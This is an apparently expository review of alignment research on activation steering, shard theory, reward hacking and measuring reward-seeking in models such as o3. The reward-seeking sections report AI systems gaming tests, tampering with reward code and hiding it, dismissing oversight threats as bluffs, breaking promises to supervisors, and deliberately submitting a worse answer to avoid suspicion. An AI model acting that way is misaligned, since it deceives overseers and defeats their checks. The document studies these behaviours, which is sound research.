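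Turner's favourite analogy has the same ambiguity. He imagined recording someone's brain activity while they watched television and smelled a doughnut, then subtracting their activity while they watched without the smell. Adding the difference later, when the person was at work, would make them want doughnuts, but it might do so by making them smell one.

### From cheese to weddings

In January 2023, when he had seen the cheese vector work in only a few mazes, Turner wrote down a 60% credence that the technique would carry over to language models, meaning that it could quickly remove or change influences on a model's decisions, such as a tendency to be nice, without further training. He lowered his credence to 35% on 4 March and raised it to 65% five days later, after seeing more results and reading some related work.

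He later claimed credit for this forecast, after Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chatbot that researchers had steered to talk obsessively about the Golden Gate Bridge, became widely popular in 2024. By then he remembered the 60% as his credence that the technique would be a big deal for language models, which is a bolder claim than the one he had recorded and harder to check. The original forecast was still good, given how little evidence he had.

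At each layer, a language model keeps a separate list of activations for every small piece of text, or *token*, that it has read. In GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2019, each list has 1,600 numbers. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced a method for such models that they called Activation Addition. The user chooses two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", along with a layer and a strength, *c*. The program pads the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens, runs the model on each, and records the activations at the chosen layer. When the model then processes the text the user actually cares about, the program changes the activations at that layer:

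new activation = old activation + *c* × (activation for "Love" − activation for "Hate").

It makes the change at the start of the text, and the rest of the forward pass runs as usual.

Suppose a model had only two activations, which were (3, 1) for "Love" and (1, 2) for "Hate". The steering vector is their difference, (2, −1). The user's prompt produces (2, 3), and the model has to continue it with either "wonderful" or "awful". The log-odds of "wonderful" are the first activation minus the second, so a difference of *d* gives "wonderful" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

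Without steering, *d* is −1 and the probability of "wonderful" is 0.27. With *c* = 1, the activations become (4, 2), *d* rises to 2, and the probability is 0.88. With *c* = 2, the activations become (6, 1) and the probability is over 0.99. The example works neatly because the later part of this imaginary model treats the direction the same way for every prompt. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models do this.

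Turner and colleagues made a vector for GPT-2-XL from a sentence about constantly discussing weddings and that sentence's negation. With the vector added, the model continued the opening "I went up to my friend and said" with talk of a wedding. When the team added a wedding vector at the best layer they found, more than 90% of the model's continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% normally. The wedding vector had almost no effect on the model's answers to nearly 30,000 general-knowledge prompts.

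The team then used steering to try to make models less toxic and to reverse the sentiment of film reviews. On prompts that tend to draw out abuse, steering lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 for OPT, an open model from Meta, and from 0.114 to 0.108 for the newer LLaMA-3. For the film reviews, the models had to continue a negative review in a positive tone. Steering raised OPT's success rate from 44.5% to 56.4% and LLaMA-3's from 41.7% to 66.9%.

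The paper calls its sentiment result state of the art, but that claim relies on comparing methods across different models. The best rival method, running on OPT, succeeded 62.4% of the time, which beats steering on the same model and loses only to steering on LLaMA-3, though the rival's text was much less fluent. Prompting was a weak baseline in these experiments, and asking OPT to be less toxic raised its toxicity score to 0.200. The team noted that it had not tested how steering affects reasoning, and it published some vectors that failed.

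The name and much of the method were older. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) coined the term "steering vector" in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. For each of a varied set of English sentences, they used gradient descent to find a vector that would make a small version of GPT-2 produce that sentence. When they added the vectors in the middle layers, the model reproduced the sentences almost perfectly.

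They also took the average of these vectors for 100 positive restaurant reviews, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and added the difference to the vector for a new review. When they multiplied the difference by 1.5 before adding it, the description of the desserts in one review changed from "very bland" to "very tasty". Activation Addition is simpler because it needs only two prompts and no search by gradient descent, but the idea of changing a language model's output by adding a difference between contrasting examples had already been published.

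### The Gemini experiment

Turner, who had joined Google DeepMind, and his colleague Mark Kurzeja tested whether steering was useful for a good modern model, which the earlier work on weddings and film reviews had not shown. They wanted to make Gemini, Google's main language model, more truthful, and they compared steering with the usual alternatives.

Subtracting activations had worked on Gemini 1.0 but did not seem to work on Gemini 1.5, so they trained their vectors instead. Their method, BiDPO, keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts a single vector by gradient descent until adding it makes the model favour correct answers over incorrect ones and subtracting it does the opposite. They trained the vector on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

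On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised accuracy on new questions by 16 percentage points. Putting the same 256 questions and answers into the prompt raised it by only 4 points. LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a model's weights, raised it by 17.8 points but trained far more parameters. Even training the vector for a single step on a single question raised accuracy by more than 10 points.

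The vector also seemed to help the model recognise made-up answers on another test, HaluEval, where its score rose from 25% to 56%. A client inside Google strongly preferred steered models to models given written instructions. But the vectors lowered scores on a broad exam of academic knowledge when the model reasoned step by step.

After Google upgraded the model, steering lost nearly all its advantages. The vector still raised TruthfulQA accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, but putting the 256 examples in the prompt now gave 95%, and LoRA at least 95%. Training on a single question no longer produced a reliable gain. In free-form answers, which the researchers rated without knowing which model had written them, steering did slightly more harm than good. The client now strongly preferred the model with written instructions.

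The HaluEval improvement had been a mistake, because someone had reversed the labels for right and wrong answers. Turner and Kurzeja also came to think that TruthfulQA was a poor dataset, on which a vector might score well by learning superficial patterns. In hindsight, steering had looked impressive partly because the first version of Gemini 1.5 was unusually bad at the main alternative, learning from examples in its prompt.

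The project ended there. In announcing the results, Turner called them "largely negative". He credited Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, whose scepticism had given stronger reason to expect this outcome than Turner's own worldview had. He still expected steering to have more specialised uses.

This counts against Turner's hopes for the method, but hardly against shard theory, which does not predict whether a vector should raise benchmark scores more than a well-chosen prompt.

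### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, soon showed that Gemini was not a special case. It tested a range of methods on 500 concepts in two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have roughly 2 billion and 9 billion weights. One task was to detect whether a passage expressed a concept, and the other was to make the model bring the concept into its answer to an ordinary instruction.

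A language model gave each steered answer three grades from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, which gives more weight to low grades. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single zero makes the whole score zero, so an incoherent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge scores zero even if the bridge is the intended concept. For each method that used a vector, the researchers chose the strength that worked best on half of the instructions, then scored the method on the other half.

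These are the averages that Wu and colleagues report for six of the methods:

| Method | Detection (0.5 = guessing, 1 = perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to do both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

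A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few interpretable components, each of which can serve as a steering vector. The method in the row above it, the difference between average activations, is the closest to Activation Addition. It detected concepts best but steered poorly. A probe's direction detected concepts almost as well, but adding it to the activations did almost nothing to steer the model. So a direction can carry a lot of information about a concept without being a good way to control the model.

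Prompting also improved with model size, from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one, while the difference between averages scored 0.24 on both. On Gemini, too, prompting worked better with a better model, and it outperformed steering.

The ranking of the methods below prompting is less settled. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatically written labels for the components of sparse autoencoders, and acknowledged that these labels were often shallow. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to choose and label the components, and found that sparse autoencoders could then come close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark, a big improvement on their score of 0.165 in the original comparison. However, LoRA itself was well behind prompting in that comparison.

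A better defence of steering is that benchmarks like these test things a model is willing to do. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, a blog post that accompanied a research paper, makes this argument in reply to the Gemini report. The post accepts that steering may not be very useful for ordinary purposes, but argues that the situations that matter most for safety are those in which prompting is not enough. A deceptive model might not become honest when prompted to, whereas a vector changes its activations whether it cooperates or not. For this reason, the paper's experiments included a model trained to misbehave only when it appeared to be unmonitored.

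This argument is reasonable, and a test in which prompting does well cannot refute it. But it considerably narrows the goal of steering, from a general way of controlling models to a tool for cases where the usual methods fail.

### Shards or directions?

Turner says that shard theory led him to steering vectors. If a model's behaviour comes from many shards, each more or less active at any moment, then adding the right vector to its activations might strengthen or weaken one of them. In a later online argument, he called the success of steering a strong prediction of his models. He also reminded his opponent that they had discussed the matter in person beforehand and that the opponent had expected the opposite result.

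A few lines of code can change what a model talks about and leave its general knowledge almost intact. This counts in his favour, because it should surprise anyone who holds the view he was attacking, that nobody can take a dangerous part out of a capable mind and keep the rest.

But the *linear representation hypothesis* is a rival explanation that doesn't involve shards. On this hypothesis, neural networks store many concepts as directions in the space of their activations, and a given direction keeps roughly the same meaning across many inputs. If so, adding the "wedding" direction should make a model write about weddings, as in the toy example above. Researchers had good reasons to believe this well before 2023. In 2013 they found that arithmetic on the numbers representing words could solve some analogies, and by 2016 others had made faces in generated images smile by adding a "smile"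 vector.

Turner and colleagues present the success of Activation Addition as experimental evidence that models represent features as directions and use them. They only speculate, in a single sentence, that steering changes which of a model's goals and priorities are active.

The experiments also test very little of what is distinctive about shard theory. The theory describes shards as influences on decisions, built up by past rewards, but GPT-2-XL learned by predicting the next token of web text and received no rewards of that kind. Making the model talk about weddings changes its topic, which does not show that it has come to value them. If "shard" means anything that makes some outputs more likely in some contexts, the linear hypothesis predicts shards too.

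Between January and March 2023, before he announced any results on language models, Turner recorded credences ranging from 35% to 65% that steering would work. These also reflect his doubts about shard theory, so they are not exactly the probabilities of success that the theory implied. But he was confident in the theory, and would presumably have given higher credences if it had clearly implied that steering would work.

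If success had a probability of 0.8 under both shard theory and the linear hypothesis, then it does not change the odds between them, even if it counts against the package-deal view. Turner admitted that he was confused about why, in theory, any of this worked. For example, he could not see why an impulse to go to the top right would not be hopelessly entangled with the layout of a particular maze. Shard theory seems to have led him to try the experiment without explaining why it succeeded.

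The linear hypothesis has problems of its own. It does not by itself explain why the two maze vectors worked in only one direction, since a line extends both ways. In the earlier layers of the Gemma models, Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made a concept more prominent only up to a point, after which it became less so. Some concepts may not lie along a line. The days of the week repeat, for instance, so a network might arrange them in a ring. The step from Monday to Tuesday would then point in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, and no single vector would represent "one day later".

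A test to separate the two explanations would have to use shard theory's claims about training history. One could reward a model for a behaviour in only one kind of situation, extract a steering vector for that behaviour, and add it in many kinds of situation. If the vector activates a shard, its effect should be strongest in situations like those in which the model earned the reward, whereas a direction with a stable meaning should work about equally well everywhere. The test would also need to control for the behaviour being easier to produce in some situations than in others.

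### What Team Shard did next

Turner continued to mentor junior researchers in a group called Team Shard at MATS, a training programme for people entering AI safety. In early 2024 one project found steering vectors without choosing a behaviour in advance. It trained small changes to an early layer to alter later activations as much as possible, then looked at what the model did. Some vectors overrode the model's safety training, and others revealed hidden behaviours that researchers had planted.

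That summer, another group introduced *gradient routing*, which controls where in a network learning takes place. In ordinary training, every example can adjust every weight. With gradient routing, a researcher labels some of the examples and blocks or weakens their adjustments outside a chosen part of the network. If all the text about virology can change only one region, deleting that region afterwards should remove much of the model's knowledge of virology. The group also used the method to train a reinforcement learner in which separate modules are responsible for different behaviours.

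Of the later projects, this is the closest to shard theory, since it deals with separate influences on behaviour inside one network. But the method imposes that separation during training, so its results cannot show that networks form shards by themselves. If anything, the method would be less useful if ordinary training already produced neat, removable parts.

In early 2025 the team turned to *unlearning*, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Existing methods mostly suppress the knowledge, and a little retraining brings it back. The team applied such a method to a model, then trained a new, randomly initialised network to imitate the result, a step called distillation. The new network learned to copy the first model's behaviour without picking up the suppressed knowledge, and retraining it to perform the unwanted skill was much harder. The finding is useful, particularly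 because AI companies already distil some of their models before release, but neither the method nor the result depends on whether models have shards.

MATS's *Team Shard* page, which advertises places for the winter of 2027, still says that shard theory helped to produce steering vectors. It lists Turner, now an independent researcher, and Alex Cloud of Anthropic as mentors. It also invites theoretically minded applicants to help formalize shard theory mathematically, and refers them to an online comment for initial thoughts. Turner had said two years earlier, in October 2024, that he hoped to supervise such work.

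## Shard theory's claim about reward, tested on language models

Shard theory's best-known claim is that rewarding an agent does not, in general, make it want reward, as Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Steering experiments reveal little about what rewards do to a trained system, and the maze network could not test the claim because it had no concept of reward. Language models have one, and by 2025 companies were training them heavily with reinforcement learning and the models were cheating on their tasks.

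### What the essay claimed

The essay mainly concerns *policy gradient* methods, which adjust a network directly so that it takes rewarded actions more often. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, the network acts, a reward arrives, and the training algorithm applies this rule:

new weights = old weights + learning rate × reward × (the direction that makes the action more likely).

Here the reward only multiplies the size of the step. A reward of 10 produces a step ten times as large as a reward of 1, and a reward of 0 changes nothing. The network does not need to receive the reward as an input, and the rule does not by itself make reward a goal of the network.

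Turner imagined someone training a robot by pressing a button whenever it put rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's computations concern rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those computations. Turner thought that if the robot later learned what the button does, it would probably not seize the button, because training had never strengthened any thoughts about doing so. A robot that cares about tidying up can also foresee that rewarding itself for pressing buttons would make it stop tidying.

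One objection is that training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward. Turner replied that evolution selected for reproductive success but did not produce creatures that mainly care about it. Selecting for reward also selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object, training favours agents that go to red objects just as much as agents that want reward.

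Part of shard theory's claim is about what reward is. Turner claimed that it is not true by definition that a trained agent pursues reward, and that a reward function does not state how good each outcome is. These claims follow from how reinforcement learning works, so no experiment on a language model could overturn them. They were still worth making, because Turner recalls that in 2022 prominent thinkers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, forecast disaster as if reinforcement learning produced reward maximisers by definition.

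But Turner also predicts in the essay that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to "intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal". This prediction could turn out to be false even if the essay's claims about definitions are all correct.

He later narrowed the essay twice. In November 2022 he withdrew the statement that policy gradient methods strengthen whatever computations came before the reward, which he said was not true in general. He replaced it with the claim that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In September 2023 he added that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which do not plan with a learned model of the environment. The LessWrong question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for many other algorithms. The narrower essay still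 covers PPO, which companies have used to train language models on human feedback.

The later dispute depends on how Turner defines "reward optimizer" at the start of the essay. He uses the term for an agent that gets lots of reward and reliably prefers "reward but no task completion" to "task completion but no reward". His example is getting the reward for eating pizza without eating the pizza. He adds that an agent can qualify "even if it doesn't contain an explicit representation of reward".

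### Cheating on tests

A language model asked to write a function may instead hardcode the answers that pass the tests. When this behaviour, called reward hacking, became common, people asked Turner whether reward was the optimisation target after all.

In December 2025 he answered that it was not. He said that "reward hacking" had covered two different things since a well-known 2016 paper. One is reward optimisation, in which the system tries to raise the reward number for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function to always return the largest possible value. The other is specification gaming, in which the system earns a high score through an unintended solution, such as hardcoding the answers. He thought that nearly everything people had observed was specification gaming, and that his essay had never been about that. He also admitted that he had drafted a post conceding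 a partial failure before he remembered this.

The boundary isn't always clear. One commenter brought up a model that was supposed to make a function run faster but instead overwrote the timer to return zero. Another replied that a timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, so tampering with it is still specification gaming, but granted that there are probably edge cases.

Turner cited *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) as evidence. In that paper, Anthropic researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it a chance to edit the code that computed its own reward. According to Turner, it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, as his essay would predict. Anthropic's published count is higher but still low, at 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in 7 of those the model also tried to hide the change.

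The low rate fits Turner's forecast but is only weak evidence for it, because someone who expects reward optimisation to emerge only after far more reinforcement learning would also have predicted a low rate in 2024. The researchers stressed that the model had tampered at all, since they had never trained it to do so.

Turner acknowledged that nobody had good data on the subtler case, in which a system leaves the reward mechanism alone but chooses actions because they maximise reward. A model's chain of thought is not enough to show whether this is happening. If it contains "to get higher reward, I should do X", "reward" may loosely mean doing well, or the model may be repeating training text about AI systems. The model may also be pursuing reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

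### The argument Turner withdrew

In the same 2025 essay, Turner gave up one of his arguments. He had argued that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system thought about reward early in training, so that training could strengthen those thoughts before other goals took hold. He had assumed that a system would not know about reward that early, much as people come to value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system.

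A language model, however, is trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. Its computations can therefore involve the concept of reward from the first episode, and by the essay's reasoning, training can then strengthen those computations. Turner had noted in 2022 that he had not analysed this case. He now gave it as one reason he thought reward optimisation was more likely than he had before. He also suspected that models learn the stereotype of the reward-seeking AI from their training text and may then behave that way. He thought it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward.

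This concession is bigger than it looks because it gives up the 2022 essay's explanation of why training would strengthen thoughts about rubbish and not thoughts about reward. Without that explanation, shard theory allows a reward-seeking shard as readily as any other kind and no longer gives much reason to expect it to stay weak.

Turner still forecast that reinforcement learning would not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser, and he wrote down what would prove him wrong. His first question resolves "yes" if a published result shows a system that meets three conditions:

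1. When it has to choose between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it chooses the reward more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks.
2. This behaviour emerged from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or training on examples of doing so.
3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns rewards. Finding an unintended way to complete the task does not count.

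The second question is whether reinforcement learning alone is responsible. A "yes" requires a "yes" to the first question and evidence that AI stereotypes did not influence the result. Researchers could get this evidence by repeating the result in a model that had never read about AI, showing that it persists after a reliable method removes those stereotypes, or credibly tracing it to the training dynamics.

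### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tests whether versions of o3, an OpenAI model, follow their grader when told what it rewards. The prompt asks for one kind of number, while a block of data that looks out of place hints that the other kind will earn a reward. Versions further through capabilities training followed the hint more often. The model also followed hints labelled "score" or "grade", but not "cost" or "loss". Late in that training, it sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that this would be misaligned, or that a person would review its reasoning. In some of those cases, it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

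As that last detail shows, the method is flawed because a capable model treats a statement in its prompt as evidence about the tester's intentions. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes two ways to learn what a model would do in other circumstances. Researchers can look inside the network for the rule it follows, or they can create those circumstances, here by changing what the model believes about its oversight, and observe what it does.

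Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, took the second route in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define *reward-seeking* as behaviour that depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. The grader may be a process that scores the model in training, scores it on a test or monitors it in use.

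The researchers used *synthetic document fine-tuning* to change a model's belief. They had a language model write about 4,600 news articles, memos, papers and other texts set in a world where the new belief is true, then trained the model under study to predict those texts. The documents described what graders or people prefer but never how AI systems respond, because the model could otherwise have imitated the responses described.

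Implanting one belief is not enough to show whether a model is trying to please its grader. If a model learns that its grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, it may start to write more of them to please the grader, or because it has inferred that users like them too. A model made a similar inference in an early trial. The team had trained it to please OpenAI's leadership, and when it read that EU law required comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership would want to comply and wrote comprehensions.

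So the researchers set the grader against someone else. They made two copies of the model. One learned that the grader prefers some feature *f* and that the other party prefers its opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. Then

grader gap = (rate of *f* in the first copy) − (rate of *f* in the second copy).

Suppose the first copy learns that the grader favours comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and it writes comprehensions in 80 of 100 programs. The second copy learns the opposite and writes them in 30 of 100. The score is the difference, 50 percentage points in favour of the grader. A model that tends to write comprehensions regardless of who favours them would use them equally often in both copies and score zero, and one that follows users' preferences would score below zero.

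For their main comparisons, Højmark and colleagues used log-odds, ln(rate / (1 − rate)), instead of raw rates. The example then gives 1.39 − (−0.85), or about 2.2. Log-odds help when a model almost always does the same thing. A fall from 98% to 90% is about 1.7 in log-odds, while a fall from 54% to 46% is only 0.3, although both are eight percentage points.

### The o3 results

The team applied the method to four checkpoints, copies of the network that OpenAI saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run for o3. The run trained capabilities, and the checkpoints had no safety training. The documents described the preferences of the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, and the requirements of a fictional EU law. The team fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three matters of coding style, six pairs of these authorities and two directions. It then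 tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over those tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints against all three opposing parties, with very strong statistical evidence in each case. On short Python problems the rise was steep and almost steady. On two of the other sets the change was smaller, and against some parties it was uncertain or slightly negative. When the grader was not involved, for example when users disagreed with the leadership, the gaps stayed near zero or changed comparatively little.

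Højmark and colleagues take the last result as a sign that the change concerns the grader and not authority in general. The result alone does not rule out a more mundane explanation, that later checkpoints absorb the documents better. If a model is indifferent between users and the leadership, better absorption will leave the gap between those two at zero but make any existing preference for the grader more visible. The team examined this explanation and several others and concluded that none adequately accounts for the rise.

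The honesty experiment has more obvious consequences. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, which it then needs to finish. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, while the other learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
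|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise at about the same rate before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing changed its behavior little. The opposite belief had a large effect. The model then kept its word because it thought honesty would be rewarded, even though it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished. The team found the same pattern in a second task, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

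The team checked the method on models with known loyalties by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, users and the leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right loyalty every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The team attributed this to that version's training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

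Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two more models. During training by Redwood, both had learned to pass programming tasks by editing the tests. On short Python problems, the average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in a model based on the open model Kimi K2.5. The larger rise in gpt-oss-120b matched Redwood's impression that it had learned to cheat more thoroughly.

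This last check assumes that the two models were reward-seekers. Nobody knew that in advance, because a model could learn a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without representing a grader at all. The result still bears directly on Turner's distinction. Training in specification gaming made the models more sensitive to what graders want, even though the documents never mentioned the tricks the models had learned. Specification gaming is different from reward-seeking, but it can apparently lead to it.

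### Wanting reward or using it

A model that wants its grader's approval for its own sake can have the same grader gap as one that seeks approval only so that nobody will retrain it and take away some other goal. Both will write comprehensions when they believe that the grader rewards comprehensions, and loops when they believe the opposite. Højmark and colleagues accept this, and their definition deliberately covers both cases. But Turner's forecast is about what a system values intrinsically, so the measurement cannot test that part of it.

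Telling the two apart requires a situation in which they would act differently. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses one called an honest test, in which the developers truthfully offer the system full control of its weights and its training inside an isolated container. A system that cares only about its present reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if this exposes it. One with longer-term plans should decline, because it could lose its deployment if exposed. The test's main weakness is that the system may not believe the offer.

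Participants in the discussion of *A Toy Environment* disagreed over whether o3 had already taken such a test. One thought that only something close to a pure reward-seeker would take such obvious bait, since a schemer would be foolish to reveal itself for so little. Another replied that the right interpretation was "we can't tell what it is". The model often convinced itself that nobody would catch it, or that the tester secretly wanted it to take the bait. It might also reason, correctly, that developers rarely retrain a model from scratch over minor misbehaviour, so even a schemer would risk little.

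Redwood Research also doubts that reward deserves so much attention. It uses *fitness-seeker* for any system that pursues influence over how the deployed model behaves, or something that leads fairly directly to that influence. One kind of fitness-seeker pursues reward on the current task. Another pursues the *return* on each action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less. When the only reward comes at the end of the task, as is usual for language models, Redwood expects these two kinds to behave exactly alike. A third kind pursues deployment, and would give up reward to secure it.

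The argument for all of these is the same as for reward-seeking. Each is a simple goal that works across all of training. A schemer must also reason that it should score well only for as long as this serves its hidden goal, and that extra reasoning might fade during training because it never makes a difference. Redwood treats rote tricks such as hardcoding answers as a separate and probably less dangerous problem.

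If Redwood is right, Turner's forecast could be true but not very reassuring, because a system whose main goal is to remain in use does not intrinsically value reward. Redwood also warns that training away visible reward-seeking may produce such a system, which is harder to detect.

### Why everyday use looks different

Højmark and colleagues collect several other cases, from 2025 and 2026, of models attending to their graders without any documents to prompt them. Two checkpoints from the o3 run reasoned about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts on tests designed to elicit such reasoning. Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and submitted a deliberately worse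 solution because a perfect score would look suspicious.

In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic not only detected an internal representation of the grader but also steered the model against it. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the model was using that representation. But most of the changes were superficial, such as fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the o3 researchers, also points out that being aware of the grader is not the same as pursuing reward.

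A programmer who uses the leading models every day argued in 2026 that they do not behave like reward-seekers in ordinary work. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated so much in one independent evaluation that the testers could not give it a meaningful score. A model that cheated like that on every request would be close to useless, but the programmer had never seen GPT-5.6 Sol look for a hidden answer key in long discussions of software design.

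The programmer distinguished between fixed habits left over from training and the flexible pursuit of reward. One test is to give the model new evidence and see whether it adapts. For instance, Fable's verbal tics presumably once pleased a grader. When a user explains that the tics are annoying, the model agrees but keeps using them, whereas a model trying to please the user would stop. On this view, models do pursue reward flexibly, but mainly when the situation looks like a graded exercise.

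One of the o3 study's researchers objected that the programmer gave too much weight to personal experience. Many people do see models cheat in everyday coding, and the study had shown models adapting to what they believed the grader wanted. The programmer accepted the study's result and said the argument was about where such behaviour appears. By the end, they disagreed less about the facts than their tone suggested.

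Good everyday behaviour is weak evidence against reward-seeking. Another commenter guessed that companies also train models on realistic work, with graders too complicated for the models to predict. The easiest way to get a high score from such a grader is to be helpful, so a reward-seeking model would be helpful on that work too.

Still, the contrast between exercises and ordinary work is roughly what shard theory predicts, since shards should be most active in situations like those that formed them. A commenter on Turner's 2025 essay described o3 as having a shard, perhaps not its main one, that wants to "solve the task" in certain coding contexts. However, a system whose only goal was to please graders would also behave differently when it thought nobody was grading.

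Researchers could implant in a model the belief that nobody grades a certain coding environment, while leaving the environment itself unchanged. A shard that responds to how the environment looks should stay active, so the model should keep gaming the tests, whereas a model that pursues the grader's approval should have no reason to.

### Did the claim change?

Turner has a good case that the distinction was already present in his 2022 essay. The essay discusses agents that value the "reward signal" and whether an AI would seize its reward button, and it never mentions specification gaming. Specification gaming doesn't require valuing reward, since someone who hardcodes answers to pass a test need not care about the number the test produces.

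The formal definition fits less well. A model that hardcodes the answers gets the reward without doing the task. If it reliably preferred this to honest work that failed the tests, it would be a reward optimiser under the 2022 definition, since that definition does not require a model to represent reward. It would not be one under the 2025 criteria, because the third condition excludes systems that do not interfere with the reward signal. Current models may not meet even the 2022 definition, because they solve many tasks honestly and so do not cheat reliably.

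The essay also relied on the broader claim when it advised researchers to stop worrying about finding objectives that are "safe to maximize". Its reason was that training would not produce an agent that maximises the reward function as written. But a model that exploits every gap between the written tests and the intended task causes developers much the same trouble as that agent would, whatever the model values.

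In this report's terms, Turner partly redefined his forecast. In 2025 he chose a narrower version that was already in his earlier text, though that text also supported a broader one, and he added a condition that makes the forecast harder to refute. The claims about definitions still hold, but the argument about early training failed for language models, as he acknowledged.

As of October 2026, none of the experiments described here resolves either prediction as "yes". The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise to complete the task, but Turner's first condition requires a model to pursue reward at the expense of the task. The toy environment comes closer to meeting that condition, because following the hint means giving the user the wrong kind of number. But it is a single artificial exercise, and the model obeys the apparent grader without trying to alter or deceive it.

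Even if Turner is wrong, evidence against him may be hard to get. OpenAI's released version of o3 followed the hints less often than the late checkpoint did, probably because of safety training. The systems most likely to meet his conditions are therefore unreleased checkpoints, which outsiders can study only if a company lets them.

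## The natural abstraction hypothesis and its author's attempts to test it

Shard theory is about what a trained system comes to want, but the alignment researcher John Wentworth started from the concepts a system uses to think about the world. People care about trees, cars and other people, but nobody can define a tree as a list of particle positions. Wentworth suspected that such definitions would be unnecessary, because the structure of the physical world leads almost any capable learner to acquire certain concepts.

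He set out this idea in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) and split it into three claims, each with its own kind of experiment.

| Claim | Content | Experiment he planned |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information that matters far away | Simulate something realistic in detail and see whether only a few numbers' worth of information reaches distant parts |
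| Human-compatibility | These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language | See whether the summaries from such a simulation are things people recognise |
| Convergence | Many different kinds of learner arrive at roughly the same summaries | Train a system in a simulated world with known abstractions and look for them inside it |

A gear, for example, contains an enormous number of atoms, but its angle is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. In a box of bouncing balls, each collision magnifies any uncertainty about the balls' positions and speeds. After a while, only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box are useful for prediction, and Wentworth thinks this holds for any observer.

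One critic has objected that even in the textbook version of this case, deriving a gas's behaviour from its molecules, the summary can't simply be read off the physics. Physicists have to choose how coarsely to group the molecules' states, and different observers might choose differently. The derivation also needs an extra assumption about the early universe.

The claims can also fail separately. The world might have compact summaries that people don't use, or people and machines might use mostly different ones. Wentworth regarded the first two claims as empirical. He thought convergence was more a matter for theorems, but expected to need experiments to find out which theorems to prove.

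### Why it would make alignment easier

If the hypothesis is true, an AI that learns about the world will form something close to the human concept of a person without anyone defining it. Researchers could then look for that concept inside the AI. In the 2023 edition of *The Plan*, a yearly account of his strategy, Wentworth hoped to understand abstraction well enough to find a good target among an AI's internal concepts and redirect the AI's search for plans towards it.

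Specifying a goal precisely would not be enough to make an AI safe. Wentworth said in 2021 that a precise specification of "strawberry on a plate" would get an AI to put a strawberry on a plate, but would not stop it from taking over the world in the process.

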